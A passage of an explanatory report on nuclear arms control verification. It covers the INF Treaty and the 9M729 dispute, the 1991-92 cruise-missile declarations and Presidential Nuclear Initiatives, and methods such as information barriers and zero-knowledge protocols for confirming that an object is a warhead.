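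### Why zero is easier to check than a ceiling

The 1987 INF Treaty avoided most of this problem by banning all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads.

When a missile is banned outright, a single sighting proves a violation, so even weak surveillance can expose one. If a state hides 100 banned missiles and the other side has a 2 percent chance of spotting each one in a year, the chance of spotting at least one is about 87 percent (1 − 0.98^100), assuming the sightings are independent. If the treaty instead sets a ceiling of 300 and the state holds 400, the other side can expect to spot eight missiles in a year, all of which might be among the 300 allowed. To prove a violation from sightings alone, it would have to see 301 different missiles.

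President Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, but the two sides spent years proposing limits, including 140 launchers each in Europe and, at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, 100 warheads each worldwide. The Soviet SS-20 missile was mobile and easy to conceal, so under any of these limits inspectors would have had to look for extra missiles among legal ones. In July 1987 General Secretary Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all intermediate-range missiles worldwide.

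Even a total ban needed a lot of checking. Inspectors first had to verify that each side had declared its missiles accurately, then watch them being destroyed. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like one from a banned missile, so American inspectors could monitor its gates continuously for up to 13 years.

The ban also covered conventional missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces' Balance*, an opinion article from the month before the signing, argues that long-range conventional cruise missiles would have let NATO strike quickly wherever an attack came, and so rely less on nuclear weapons. The negotiators had found it hard to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones, and banning both meant they no longer had to. Washington could accept such a ban on land, but it would have been much harder to accept at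 sea, where the US Navy came to depend on conventional cruise missiles.

By May 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), crews burned or blew up the stages of ballistic missiles, cut cruise missiles in two lengthwise and sawed launchers apart, with inspectors from the other side present. After demolishing a launcher's shelter, they had to leave the wrecked foundation visible to satellites for six months or until an inspection. The rules for the warhead were much looser. Its owner kept the nuclear material and could remove the nuclear device and guidance system before the missile reached the destruction site, where crews crushed the empty front section.

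### The 9M729 dispute

The ban also depended on a missile's range, which nobody can see from the outside. The treaty listed existing missiles by name. The Soviets maintained that the SS-23 had never flown 500 kilometers in a test and was listed only because the Americans insisted, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. For missiles developed later, the parties had only the range limit to go by.

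In 2014 the Obama administration said that Russia had developed and tested a ground-launched cruise missile, now known as the 9M729, in violation of the INF Treaty. Russia denied the violation. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the American military, told Congress that Russia had begun deploying the missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Russian officials acknowledged the missile existed but said it could not fly more than 500 kilometers.

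The range of Russia's 9M729 missile was a much narrower question than how many warheads a country has. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia settle it by showing a 9M729 to American experts, under procedures worked out by the treaty's own commission. The experts would examine features that determine range, such as the size of the fuel tank, and Russia could cover up the rest. Instead, *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson) recounts, the United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw unless Russia dismantled the missile. The treaty lapsed that August.

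Better evidence came years later from wreckage. *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) describes ten photographs of debris that Ukrainian law enforcement sources gave to Reuters. Some fragments are marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, thought they appeared to come from that missile, and analysts at the defense intelligence company Janes thought it highly likely. Ukrainian officials and sources say Russia fired the missile twice in 2022, 23 times between August and October 2025, and at least four times on 17 February 2026. Ukrainian prosecutors say one fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometers before hitting a house near Lviv, where five people died.

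The identification looks solid, although Reuters could not establish where and when the photographs were taken. Ukrainian prosecutors are the only source for the distance. If they are right, the missile flew more than twice as far as Russia had said it could, and Russia's account can be true only if engineers extended the range after the treaty ended. Firing the missile in Ukraine broke no treaty, because the treaty had already ended.

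The ban let the United States accuse Russia of a violation over one type of missile, the 9M729, without having to count anything. But Russia did not return to compliance, and in five years the two governments never agreed on the facts. The wreckage of 9M729s fired at Ukraine does not show how many nuclear warheads Russia has for the missile, or whether it has any, because the missile can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. So can the Oreshnik, a newer ballistic missile that Russia has also fired at Ukraine and that the treaty would have banned.

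### Uses that look alike

Jane Vaynman, Coe's co-author on the trade-off between transparency and security, has since worked with the political scientist Tristan Volpe on why that trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They focus on two features of technologies with both military and civilian uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast it could be converted. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

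Poor distinguishability forces inspectors to get closer, and high integration means that getting closer shows them more of what the agreement does not cover. When a technology has both problems, there may be no level of inspection that would catch cheating without revealing too much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone.

Their best evidence comes from cases in which the technology changed. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities as military missiles, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because military missiles were in silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and SALT followed. With satellites, changes in technology made limits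 harder to agree on. As spacecraft became able to dock with one another, a repair vehicle became hard to tell from a weapon, and armed forces came to rely on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Five of the 29 cases fall in the dead zone, and an agreement limited only one of them, biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe count that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support for their argument because governments could not verify it. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim from "no agreement" to "no verifiable agreement". They also say that technology is one influence among several. They expect military AI to end up in the dead zone, and suggest that governments may do better to regulate how states use such technology than what they possess.

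Their framework fits short-range nuclear weapons if nuclear and conventional replace military and civilian. This change is needed because a conventional cruise missile is easy to tell from anything civilian but hard to tell from its nuclear version. An Iskander truck looks the same in either role, and converting it takes only as long as bringing a warhead from the depot. Armies at war also use these launchers routinely, so an inspector looking for nuclear warheads would learn about conventional units, their bases and their supplies. Silo missiles, by contrast, have only a nuclear role and are kept apart from the rest of the armed forces.

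The change in rockets during the 1960s suggests that states could address the problem by making the two uses look different. SALT II required something like this for bombers. For short-range weapons, it would mean building separate nuclear launchers that could not fire conventional missiles, and armies would lose the flexibility that made dual-capable launchers attractive. The INF Treaty instead banned both nuclear and conventional versions. Such a ban would require states to give up more now than it did in 1987. Russia now fires conventionally armed missiles of the banned ranges at Ukraine, and several European members of NATO are trying to buy or develop long-range weapons.

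## Promises without inspection: cruise missiles at sea and the withdrawals of 1991-92

In 1991 and early 1992, Washington and Moscow twice accepted promises instead of limits they could verify. In July 1991 they left sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles out of START I and agreed to declare each year how many they planned to deploy. Then, between September 1991 and January 1992, Presidents Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from service, without negotiating a text.

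### Why cruise missiles at sea resisted counting

A sea-launched cruise missile flies like a small pilotless jet from a ship or submarine to a target up to a few thousand kilometers away. The American model, the Tomahawk, came in nuclear and conventional versions. For most of the START negotiations, the Soviet Union tried to bring the nuclear versions under the treaty. The United States refused, arguing that the missiles were not strategic and that limits on them were "inherently unverifiable", according to FAS's copy of the US government's own commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*.

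*Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) makes the technical case for that second claim. It is the public summary of a classified study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. OTA looked for signs that could reveal the missiles at each stage, from flight tests through production and storage to loading on a ship, and expected satellites and other remote sensors to be of limited use at every stage. Nor did the missiles all pass through one site that inspectors could watch, as INF Treaty inspectors could watch the gates of the factory at Votkinsk.

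OTA then asked what inspectors could add if a treaty limited nuclear missiles but allowed conventional ones. They could not find a hidden stockpile or a small number of secretly deployed missiles, and they would have great difficulty detecting preparations to load illegal ones. But they could track day-to-day deployments on ships at sea if the two navies accepted a combination of measures, which might include inspections on board. Inspections would also force a cheater to move illegal work to secret sites, which costs money and risks exposure. OTA's answer was therefore less absolute than the government's, since it found that inspectors could probably monitor missiles on ships, though not in storage.

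Engineers could also design a conventional missile so that a crew could swap its warhead for a nuclear one or so that its conventional warhead would accept nuclear parts later. Unclassified reports suggested that neither side's long-range missiles allowed this at the time. OTA thought a ban on convertible designs was probably necessary for any future limit but far from sufficient.

The US Navy objected to the inspections themselves. An article published by the Naval Submarine League, an association of American submariners, explained that a treaty would probably limit only nuclear missiles, so Soviet inspectors would have to examine the conventional missiles aboard American submarines to confirm that they were not nuclear. The article predicted that Moscow would refuse such a scheme and argued that the US Navy "certainly should reject it" too. Such inspections would also have undercut the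 Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons.

Some American defense analysts still thought that a ban on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, or on all short-range naval nuclear weapons, would benefit the United States. The military balance lends their view some support. In his chapter for Pomper and colleagues, Nikolai Sokov writes that the Soviet Navy believed it stood no chance against the American one without relying almost exclusively on nuclear weapons. Removing them from both fleets would therefore have favored the United States, which had the stronger conventional navy. The Reagan and Bush administrations nevertheless rejected the idea, with strong support from the U.S. Navy.

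### A ceiling of 880 outside the treaty

The American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged identically worded declarations on cruise missiles in Moscow on 31 July 1991, the day the presidents signed START I. The declarations were politically but not legally binding, so either government could withdraw without legal penalty, and the other could respond only politically. For the same reason, President Bush did not need the Senate's consent and sent it the declarations for information.

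Each government promised to announce every year the largest number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. It could raise or lower these figures each year, but the number deployed could never exceed 880. The ceiling applied only to nuclear missiles with a range above 600 kilometers that were aboard ships and submarines. Neither government limited how many such missiles it could own. According to the commentary reproduced by FAS, 880 was more than the United States had or planned to have, so the ceiling did not require Washington to give up any missiles.

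The two sides also disagreed about shorter-range missiles. The United States wanted to include them because Soviet ships could fire them at American coastal targets. The Soviet Union, the only side with nuclear missiles that had ranges between 300 and 600 kilometers, wanted the cutoff at 600 and cited SALT II as precedent. They agreed to exchange numbers for missiles in that range confidentially each year and to leave them out of the ceiling of 880. Washington's concern that the short-range missiles could hit the United States is hard to reconcile with the claim that cruise missiles at sea were not strategic.

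The governments also agreed to exchange confidential lists of the classes of ship and submarine that could carry the missiles. They agreed to forgo cruise missiles with more than one nuclear warhead, which neither had, and promised to keep looking for a way to verify limits. According to the American commentary, nobody had found one and the two sides were holding no talks about it.

The ceiling covered deployed missiles, the one quantity that OTA thought inspectors might be able to monitor, but it came with no inspections. A parallel Soviet promise about the Tu-22M bomber, which the United States called the Backfire, was easier to check. The United States had wanted START I to count it as a heavy bomber. Moscow instead declared that it would have no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy, and would not give them intercontinental range, whether by in-flight refueling or other means.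 This declaration was also only politically binding, but satellites could photograph the aircraft on their airfields, so the United States did not have to rely on the promise alone.

### What the three presidents announced

On 27 September 1991, less than two months after signing START I, President Bush announced that the United States would remove all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft, including the nuclear Tomahawks. According to the Congressional Research Service, he did not consult Moscow first or make the withdrawal conditional on a Soviet response. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with pledges of his own, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. Analysts call these announcements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

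| Type of weapon | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads for short-range ground missiles, artillery shells, landmines | Withdraw all land-based weapons with ranges under 300 miles from overseas bases | Destroy all | Destroy all |
| Naval weapons | Remove all from ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Remove all from ships, submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy some | Destroy one-third |
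| Air-defense warheads | Not covered | Remove all; destroy some | Destroy half |
| Air force bombs and missiles | Bombs for aircraft based overseas not affected; NATO halved their number in Europe later in 1991 | No cut promised | Destroy half |

The table follows the Congressional Research Service, but Sokov summarizes the Russian commitments differently. He writes that Russia had to dismantle all its nuclear landmines and artillery shells but could either dismantle its other warheads for ground forces, including those for missiles, or put them in central storage. Russia should have no warheads left from its 1991 short-range missiles if the Service is right, but could have kept them in storage without breaking its commitments if Sokov is. The commitments came from speeches, so there is no agreed text to consult, as there would be with a treaty.

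For years the United States had refused a limit on cruise missiles at sea because it could not verify one. In September 1991 it withdrew its own without asking for any way to verify that the Soviet Union had done the same. Detection had not improved, but the American weapons had become less useful and the Soviet ones more dangerous to leave in place. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, had collapsed, and Soviet troops had moved east beyond the range of many of the American weapons. Port visits by ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons had also caused friction with allies such as Japan and New Zealand.

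OTA had similarly argued that governments should judge possible cheating by its cost, risk and potential advantage, as well as its technical feasibility. With several thousand strategic weapons on each side, a few dozen or even a few hundred hidden cruise missiles might not matter much. They would matter more if the two countries made deep cuts in those weapons.

### Why speed mattered

The Soviet Union had kept short-range nuclear weapons at nearly 600 bases, some of them in Eastern Europe and in republics that were moving toward independence. The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised doubts about who controlled the weapons. Sokov writes that shortly before the Soviet breakup, the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a nationalist movement, tried to seize nuclear warheads for interceptor aircraft. The military sent Tu-22M bombers to collect the warheads, and the bombers took off as an armed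 militia approached the base. After that the military quietly began to bring short-range weapons home from republics that had no strategic ones.

A treaty would have come too late, since START I did not enter into force until 1994 and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Bush spoke. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) presents the episode as a model for reductions that a government can make without asking its legislature.

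The pledges were only partly responsible for the move. Soviet forces had probably removed their short-range weapons from Eastern Europe and the southern Caucasus before the announcements, and Sokov thinks the withdrawal from the republics was nearly complete by then. He credits the pledges with giving that withdrawal a push when the central government had almost lost control of events in the republics.

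Ukraine was the hardest case. Its government halted the removal of weapons on 23 February 1992 while it reconsidered its terms for giving them up. Russia then agreed to ensure that every short-range weapon taken from Ukraine was dismantled, and the two countries signed a protocol on how to account for them. Trains and trucks were carrying the weapons again in April, and the last ones reached Russia in May. About ten years later, rumors spread that Ukraine had secretly kept up to 200 of the weapons, and the records made under the protocol helped dispel them.

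### What each side removed

The American side is fairly clear. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States began dismantling roughly 2,150 warheads from its land-based forces, including 850 for Lance missiles and 1,300 artillery shells. It took about 500 weapons off ships and submarines and planned to eliminate around 900 nuclear depth bombs. After NATO decided to halve its air-delivered weapons, about 700 more were sent back from Europe. American forces had completed the withdrawals from overseas bases and the fleet by mid-1992. Dismantling some types of warhead took most of the 1990s because only the Pantex plant in Texas did the work.

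The available information on Russia's withdrawals is mostly estimates and percentages. By some estimates, Russia had taken its naval weapons off ships and submarines by the end of 1993, while army and air force weapons stayed in the field until 1996 and 1997. Russia was slower than the United States to destroy the warheads. Some American analysts suspected that Moscow wanted to be able to redeploy them. Others thought it was short of money, or was waiting to destroy them along with older weapons it already planned to retire.

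In 2005 Russia announced that it had cut its non-strategic arsenal by 75 percent since 1991. Two years later General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who headed the directorate that looks after Russia's warheads, said that Russia had exceeded its 1991-92 promises, which amounted to a cut of only 64 percent. But Russia has never published the size of the arsenal from which it calculates the cut, and outside estimates for 1991 run from 15,000 to 21,700 weapons. A 75 percent cut would leave 3,750 weapons at the low end and about 5,400 at the high end. The difference, around 1,700, is close to most analysts' estimates of Russia's entire non-strategic arsenal today. Russia kept repeating the 75 percent figure for years, although it was still dismantling weapons.

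The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 nuclear weapons from service, and calls this the deepest reduction in arsenals to date.

### The dispute over Russian compliance

The day after New START expired, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused Russia of disregarding the pledges in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said Russia had failed to remove or destroy its theater-range weapons since 1992 and had instead "modernized and expanded those nuclear forces", and he used this to argue that New START had been flawed from the beginning (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026).

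DiNanno's charge that Russia removed and destroyed nothing is very hard to believe as worded. Public estimates of Russia's arsenal fell from at least 15,000 weapons to about 2,000, and they would have to be wrong by thousands of warheads for the charge to be true. The claim that Russia has expanded its arsenal is true only of recent years, in which estimates have risen slowly from a low of about 1,800.

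Russia has modernized, but the pledges mostly concerned existing weapons. Sokov mentions one exception, in which both sides renounced future ship- and aircraft-launched nuclear missiles with missions similar to those of the missiles banned by the INF Treaty. If he is right, a nuclear version of the Kalibr, a newer Russian sea-launched cruise missile, would be the best evidence for the American charge. But the Kalibr can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so seeing one on a ship does not show which it has.

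Russia says that it kept its promises and exceeded them, but in October 2004 its Foreign Ministry announced that they no longer bind it, because they were a gesture of goodwill and the security situation had since changed. Only half a year earlier, a Russian official had confirmed that Moscow was keeping to them and had offered to speed up the reductions if Western countries helped pay. Sokov found no indication that Russia had broken any of its commitments up to then and regards the announcement as mainly political. It still weakens any US complaint about what Russia did afterwards, because a political commitment has no rules about withdrawal.

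The clearest disagreement over the meaning of the pledges concerns the Russian Navy. It had to move its short-range warheads off its ships and into "central" storage, which nobody had defined. Americans took the term to mean a depot far from the ships and aircraft that would use the weapons. The Soviet system counted a depot as central if Verkhovtsev's directorate controlled it, wherever it stood. So Russia put the warheads in depots at naval bases, very close to the piers. By the late 1990s at the latest, its crews were practicing quick transfers and could rearm the ships within hours. Russia did not answer American protests. Verkhovtsev confirmed in 2007 that the remaining naval warheads were ashore and said that Russia could deploy them if necessary. Russia had complied by its own definition, but the arrangement defeated much of what Washington thought Russia had promised.

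Verkhovtsev also said that Russia had finished eliminating its ground forces' warheads. If the army's Iskander missile has nuclear warheads, as analysts assume, Russia may have built new ones, kept old ones or converted them from other uses. Each would mean something different for the compliance dispute, and outsiders cannot tell which happened.

Settling any of this would require records that the two governments have never exchanged, showing how many weapons of each type existed in 1991, where they went, and which ones the plants dismantled. The initiatives created no duty to provide this data and no right to inspect. Russia has consistently refused to publish its numbers. The United States has also kept secrets about these weapons. It announced in 1992 that its ships no longer carried tactical nuclear weapons, but in February 2006 the Navy issued a new order telling personnel not to disclose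 whether ships had them aboard, according to Nukestrat's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006).

The protocol with Ukraine suggests that records were missing more by choice than because of technical limits. Russia and Ukraine agreed on the protocol within weeks, during a political crisis. Accounting for a known group of weapons moving in one direction is much easier than accounting for an entire arsenal, but the protocol worked because Ukraine would not release the weapons without it. The United States had no such leverage in 1991 and did not seek it. Bush wanted the Soviet weapons moved quickly, and asking Moscow for an inventory might have delayed the withdrawal.

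### What the promises were worth

The pledges worked best where other governments could see the results. Governments in Eastern Europe and the newly independent states could notice whether Soviet units still guarded weapons on their territory. No other government could observe this inside Russia, and the Congressional Research Service calls the status of the weapons there far less certain.

After leaving office as secretary of Russia's Security Council, General Alexander Lebed said that officials had been unable to locate a significant number of portable nuclear mines. Press accounts put the number missing at more than 100. According to Sokov, a full check that Lebed himself had ordered matched the records to the weapons and found none missing. But Russia carried out that check itself, and other countries had to take its word for the result.

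As a response to the breakup of the Soviet Union, the initiatives were probably better than any treaty the two sides could have written in the time available. They took short-range nuclear weapons off ships and away from troops, so that using one would first require bringing its warhead out of storage. This took months for the American forces and a few years for the Russian ones. But the initiatives could not show how many warheads remained or stop either side from reversing course. The United States has since begun to reverse course. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm nor Deny*, describe the return of a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, the kind of weapon Bush withdrew in 1991.

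## How to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design

The National Academies point out that under a treaty limiting warheads, a state has little reason to pass off a dummy as a warhead during a count, because the dummy would use up part of the state's own limit. Inspectors therefore would not have to prove that every object they counted was real. But if a treaty gives credit for destroying warheads, a state could present dummies for dismantling and keep the real weapons. The 1967 test with real and fake weapons showed that inspectors who look closely enough to recognize fakes also learn secrets. Since then, engineers have looked for ways to tell inspectors only whether an object is genuine.

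### Checking for agreed properties

Inspectors using the attribute method check an object for a few properties that every warhead of its kind should have, such as containing weapon-grade plutonium. The object passes if each measurement meets an agreed limit. The method works best on pits, the plutonium or uranium cores of most warheads, because plutonium pits are more alike than whole weapons are.

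The United States developed such a system for pits that Russia planned to store at Mayak, in a building the United States was helping to fund. American engineers demonstrated it to Russian scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in August 2000. It checked six attributes using only the radiation that plutonium emits. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit gamma rays at slightly different energies, so comparing the strength of the two signals shows whether the plutonium is weapon-grade. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified.

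A plutonium-240 atom releases several neutrons at once when it splits, so the engineers counted neutrons arriving singly, in pairs and in threes to estimate the amount of plutonium-240. They then used the isotope ratio to estimate the total plutonium mass. Eight neutron detectors around the object tested its symmetry, and each count had to fall within 15 percent of the average. The system also tested whether the plutonium was metal, as it is in a weapon, or oxide.

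Inspectors have to know the limits, so the limits must not reveal secrets. The United States set the minimum mass at half a kilogram of plutonium, which is probably well below the average for a pit. A limit close to the true mass would have revealed it, and measurement error would have made some genuine pits fail. But a low limit makes cheating easier. The physicists' model plutonium warheads from 1990 each contain 4 kilograms, so a state could recast one core as up to eight small metal balls that pass the mass test and are also symmetrical and weapon-grade.

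Checking an object against a list of properties works less well for whole weapons, whose designs differ too much for one list to fit them all. The National Academies thought the method was unlikely to work well on its own for whole weapons, because a state could build cheap dummies with only the listed properties. The method also works poorly on uranium unless inspectors use a neutron source.

### Matching a known warhead

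Inspectors can instead compare the object with a warhead they already trust to be genuine. They record the radiation from this reference warhead as a template and check whether later objects of the same type match it. The United States and Russia have used templates for decades to identify their own weapons. Russian specialists call them "radiation passports".

Tests on real American weapons went well. One system, tested at the Pantex plant in Texas, compared an object's gamma-ray readings with a template and expressed the mismatch as a single number. The number should be about 1 if the object is the same type as the template, and a cutoff of 2 or 3 would separate matches from mismatches. The system matched every weapon to the template for its own type and to no other. It could not tell apart some components with very similar designs, but a treaty would not need it to. Another system, which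 uses a neutron source, distinguished 16 types of weapon and component in a blind test. Gamma-ray readings alone should be enough for American weapons uranium, because it contains traces of uranium-232 from reactor fuel, and uranium-232 emits penetrating gamma rays.

A template is harder to fake than a list of attributes, but it is useful only if the reference warhead is real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes how inspectors could obtain a real one. They would arrive unannounced at a missile base and choose a deployed weapon at random. A state is unlikely to put dummies on missiles it relies on, so a warhead chosen this way is likely to be real. Inspectors and hosts would then escort it together to the inspection site, using seals that reveal tampering.

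Inspectors could check a stored strategic warhead by comparing it with a deployed one of the same type, but this method works much less well for short-range weapons. Russia is thought to keep its short-range warheads in depots. A state could fill part of a depot with dummies without weakening any unit on alert, so choosing a warhead there at random would prove less. A trustworthy reference would therefore be hardest to find for the weapons that the strategic treaties left out.

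The template is also secret, and it has to be kept from one inspection to the next. The two sides could lock it in a safe that opens only with a combination from each of them. Or the host could keep it, and at each inspection the equipment would display a short code computed from the data. If the code matched the earlier one, inspectors would know that nobody had altered the template, without learning what it contained.

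### Turning a secret measurement into yes or no

With either method, the equipment collects information that the host wants to hide. Engineers therefore put the detector and computer in a sealed, shielded enclosure called an information barrier, which shows only the result. In the Los Alamos demonstration, a green or red light showed whether the object had passed each of the six tests. The enclosure stored its data only in memory that loses its contents when the power is off.

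Both sides then have to trust the box. The host worries that a hidden transmitter or memory chip could leak its secrets, while the inspectors worry that the box lights up green whenever the host sends it a signal. If the host builds the box, it can be sure there is no transmitter, but the inspectors need proof that the box gives correct results. One solution is for the host to build several identical units and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

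Engel and Danagoulian suggest instead that the inspectors supply n copies and the host take apart all but two, which the two sides would then use interchangeably. If the inspectors had rigged two copies, the chance that those two survived would be 2/[n(n − 1)]. With ten copies, that is 1 in 45.

Taking a unit apart helps only if people can tell what is inside. Modern chips contain millions of components about 50 nanometers across, which are too small to show up in X-ray images (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose larger parts are easier to examine, but somebody still has to check their software.

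### What governments tested and where they stopped

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, worked together in the Trilateral Initiative. It aimed to let the agency confirm that plutonium and uranium removed from weapons programs did not return to them. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) says the initiative arose because the agency's ordinary safeguards were inadequate. IAEA inspectors normally measure material directly, which would have exposed the secrets of weapon parts. The partners therefore worked on attribute tests behind an information barrier, but the IAEA never inspected weapon material under the initiative.

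Scientists from Brookhaven National Laboratory demonstrated a template system to their Russian counterparts in 1997, three years before the Los Alamos demonstration. The Los Alamos system then lost much of its purpose because Russia decided to reshape the plutonium before putting it in the Mayak store. Plain shapes reveal less about a weapon's design, but they also give inspectors less reason to believe that the plutonium came from a weapon. In early 2005 the two governments still had not agreed on how to monitor the store.

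Britain began its own research after a defense review in 1998, and in 2005 it offered to work with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Norway joined in 2007. According to Cliff and colleagues, this was the first such collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries build nuclear weapons, so Britain could not let Norwegian inspectors learn the design of its warheads.

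The two countries developed an information barrier and studied managed access, meaning rules for letting inspectors into secret buildings without showing them everything. They also staged a practice inspection, with a first visit to get to know the site and a second to monitor the dismantling. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon's plutonium, so the exercise could test procedures, access rules and seals, but not whether the equipment would recognize a real warhead.

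The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has extended this kind of cooperation to more than 25 states. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative lead the partnership, and its members are developing tools and procedures for a future treaty. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm that another has dismantled its warheads under an arms control agreement.

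The American template and attribute systems worked when engineers demonstrated them, so technical failure does not explain why governments stopped. But a demonstration for invited scientists is an easier test than deliberate cheating, which the equipment would have to withstand. Some researchers also came to think that information barriers were the wrong approach. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection equipment so complex that they may reduce confidence in a treaty.

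### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Another approach is to avoid collecting the secret design information at all. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies such proofs to a state's records of its warheads, but inspectors cannot tell from a record whether the object it describes is real. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a physical version that compares the objects themselves.

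The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through an object toward a row of detectors. The object blocks some of the neutrons from each detector, depending on what lies in the way. Together the detectors' counts form an image like an X-ray, which would reveal the design if the inspectors could read it. To prevent this, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, so that each one starts with a count equal to the number of neutrons the reference warhead will block from it.

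Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, but only 300 reach it through the reference warhead. The host preloads that detector with 700. Where 650 neutrons get through another part of the warhead, the host preloads the detector with 350. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, so the image is uniform, as if there had been no object.

| What stands in front of the detector | Neutrons that get through | Preload | Total |
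|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| A fake that lets more neutrons through | 400 | 700 | 1,100 |
| The fake, with a preload made to suit it | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| A genuine warhead, with the preload made for the fake | 300 | 600 | 900 |

Neutron counts vary at random by about the square root of their average, so an expected count of 1,000 is uncertain by about 32. A reading of 900 or 1,100 is off by about three times that amount, which is enough to raise suspicion and justify another measurement.

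Inspectors could learn the secret from the random variation in the counts. If the host set every preload to exactly 700, only the count of neutrons coming through the warhead would vary, by about 17 around an average of 300. Inspectors who saw many readings could work back from 17 to 300. The host therefore has to create the preload with an ordinary neutron exposure that averages 700 and varies as other counts do. The total then varies by about 32, just as it would with no object there, so the inspectors learn nothing from the variation.

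The table also shows how a host could cheat. The inspectors cannot see the preloads, so the host could preload a detector with 600 to match the fake. To prevent this, the host has to hand over all the preloaded detectors before the inspectors decide at random which ones to put behind which object. With one reference warhead, one fake and one preload made for each, the cheating works only half the time. The other half of the time, the detectors are swapped, and the reference reads 900 and the fake 1,100. Each further round halves the host's chance of escaping detection, which falls to 1 in 32 after five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

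Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extended the calculation to larger groups. Suppose there are n objects and only the reference is genuine. The host's best strategy is to make preloads to suit all the fakes, and its chance of escaping detection is then at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where β is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. For ten objects and a β of 10 percent, the host's chance of escaping is 19 percent in a single round. Repeating the test lowers it as far as the two sides want.

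If the host cheats, the readings differ from 1,000 and reveal something about the objects to the inspectors, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. A careless host who prepared a preload badly would give away information in the same way.

The method also depends on inspectors not being able to tell a fresh count from a preloaded one. In Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, Glaser asked whether somebody could do this. If so, an inspector could ignore the preloaded 700 and read the fresh 300. Philippe and colleagues deal with this by letting inspectors see only the totals, counted by an agreed technique in front of both parties.

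Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) also objected that the method makes it considerably harder to keep track of the reference warhead between inspections. In Philippe and colleagues' version, that warhead is used in every inspection, so both sides would have to guard it for as long as the agreement lasted. A stored template does not have this drawback. The reviewers still thought choosing preloads and equipment at the last minute could be valuable.

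### Experiments with stand-ins

University laboratories have no warheads, so researchers have tested these ideas on ordinary materials or small pieces of uranium. In the table, p is the probability that random variation alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one measured. A small p means the object probably differs from the reference. Where the table gives standard deviations, a larger number means a clearer difference.

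| Method | Test objects | Measuring time | Genuine object | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded detectors (2016) | Patterns of aluminum and steel cubes | Ten exposures of about 4 minutes | Passed, p = 0.47 | Three clearly rejected, one borderline at p = 0.013 |
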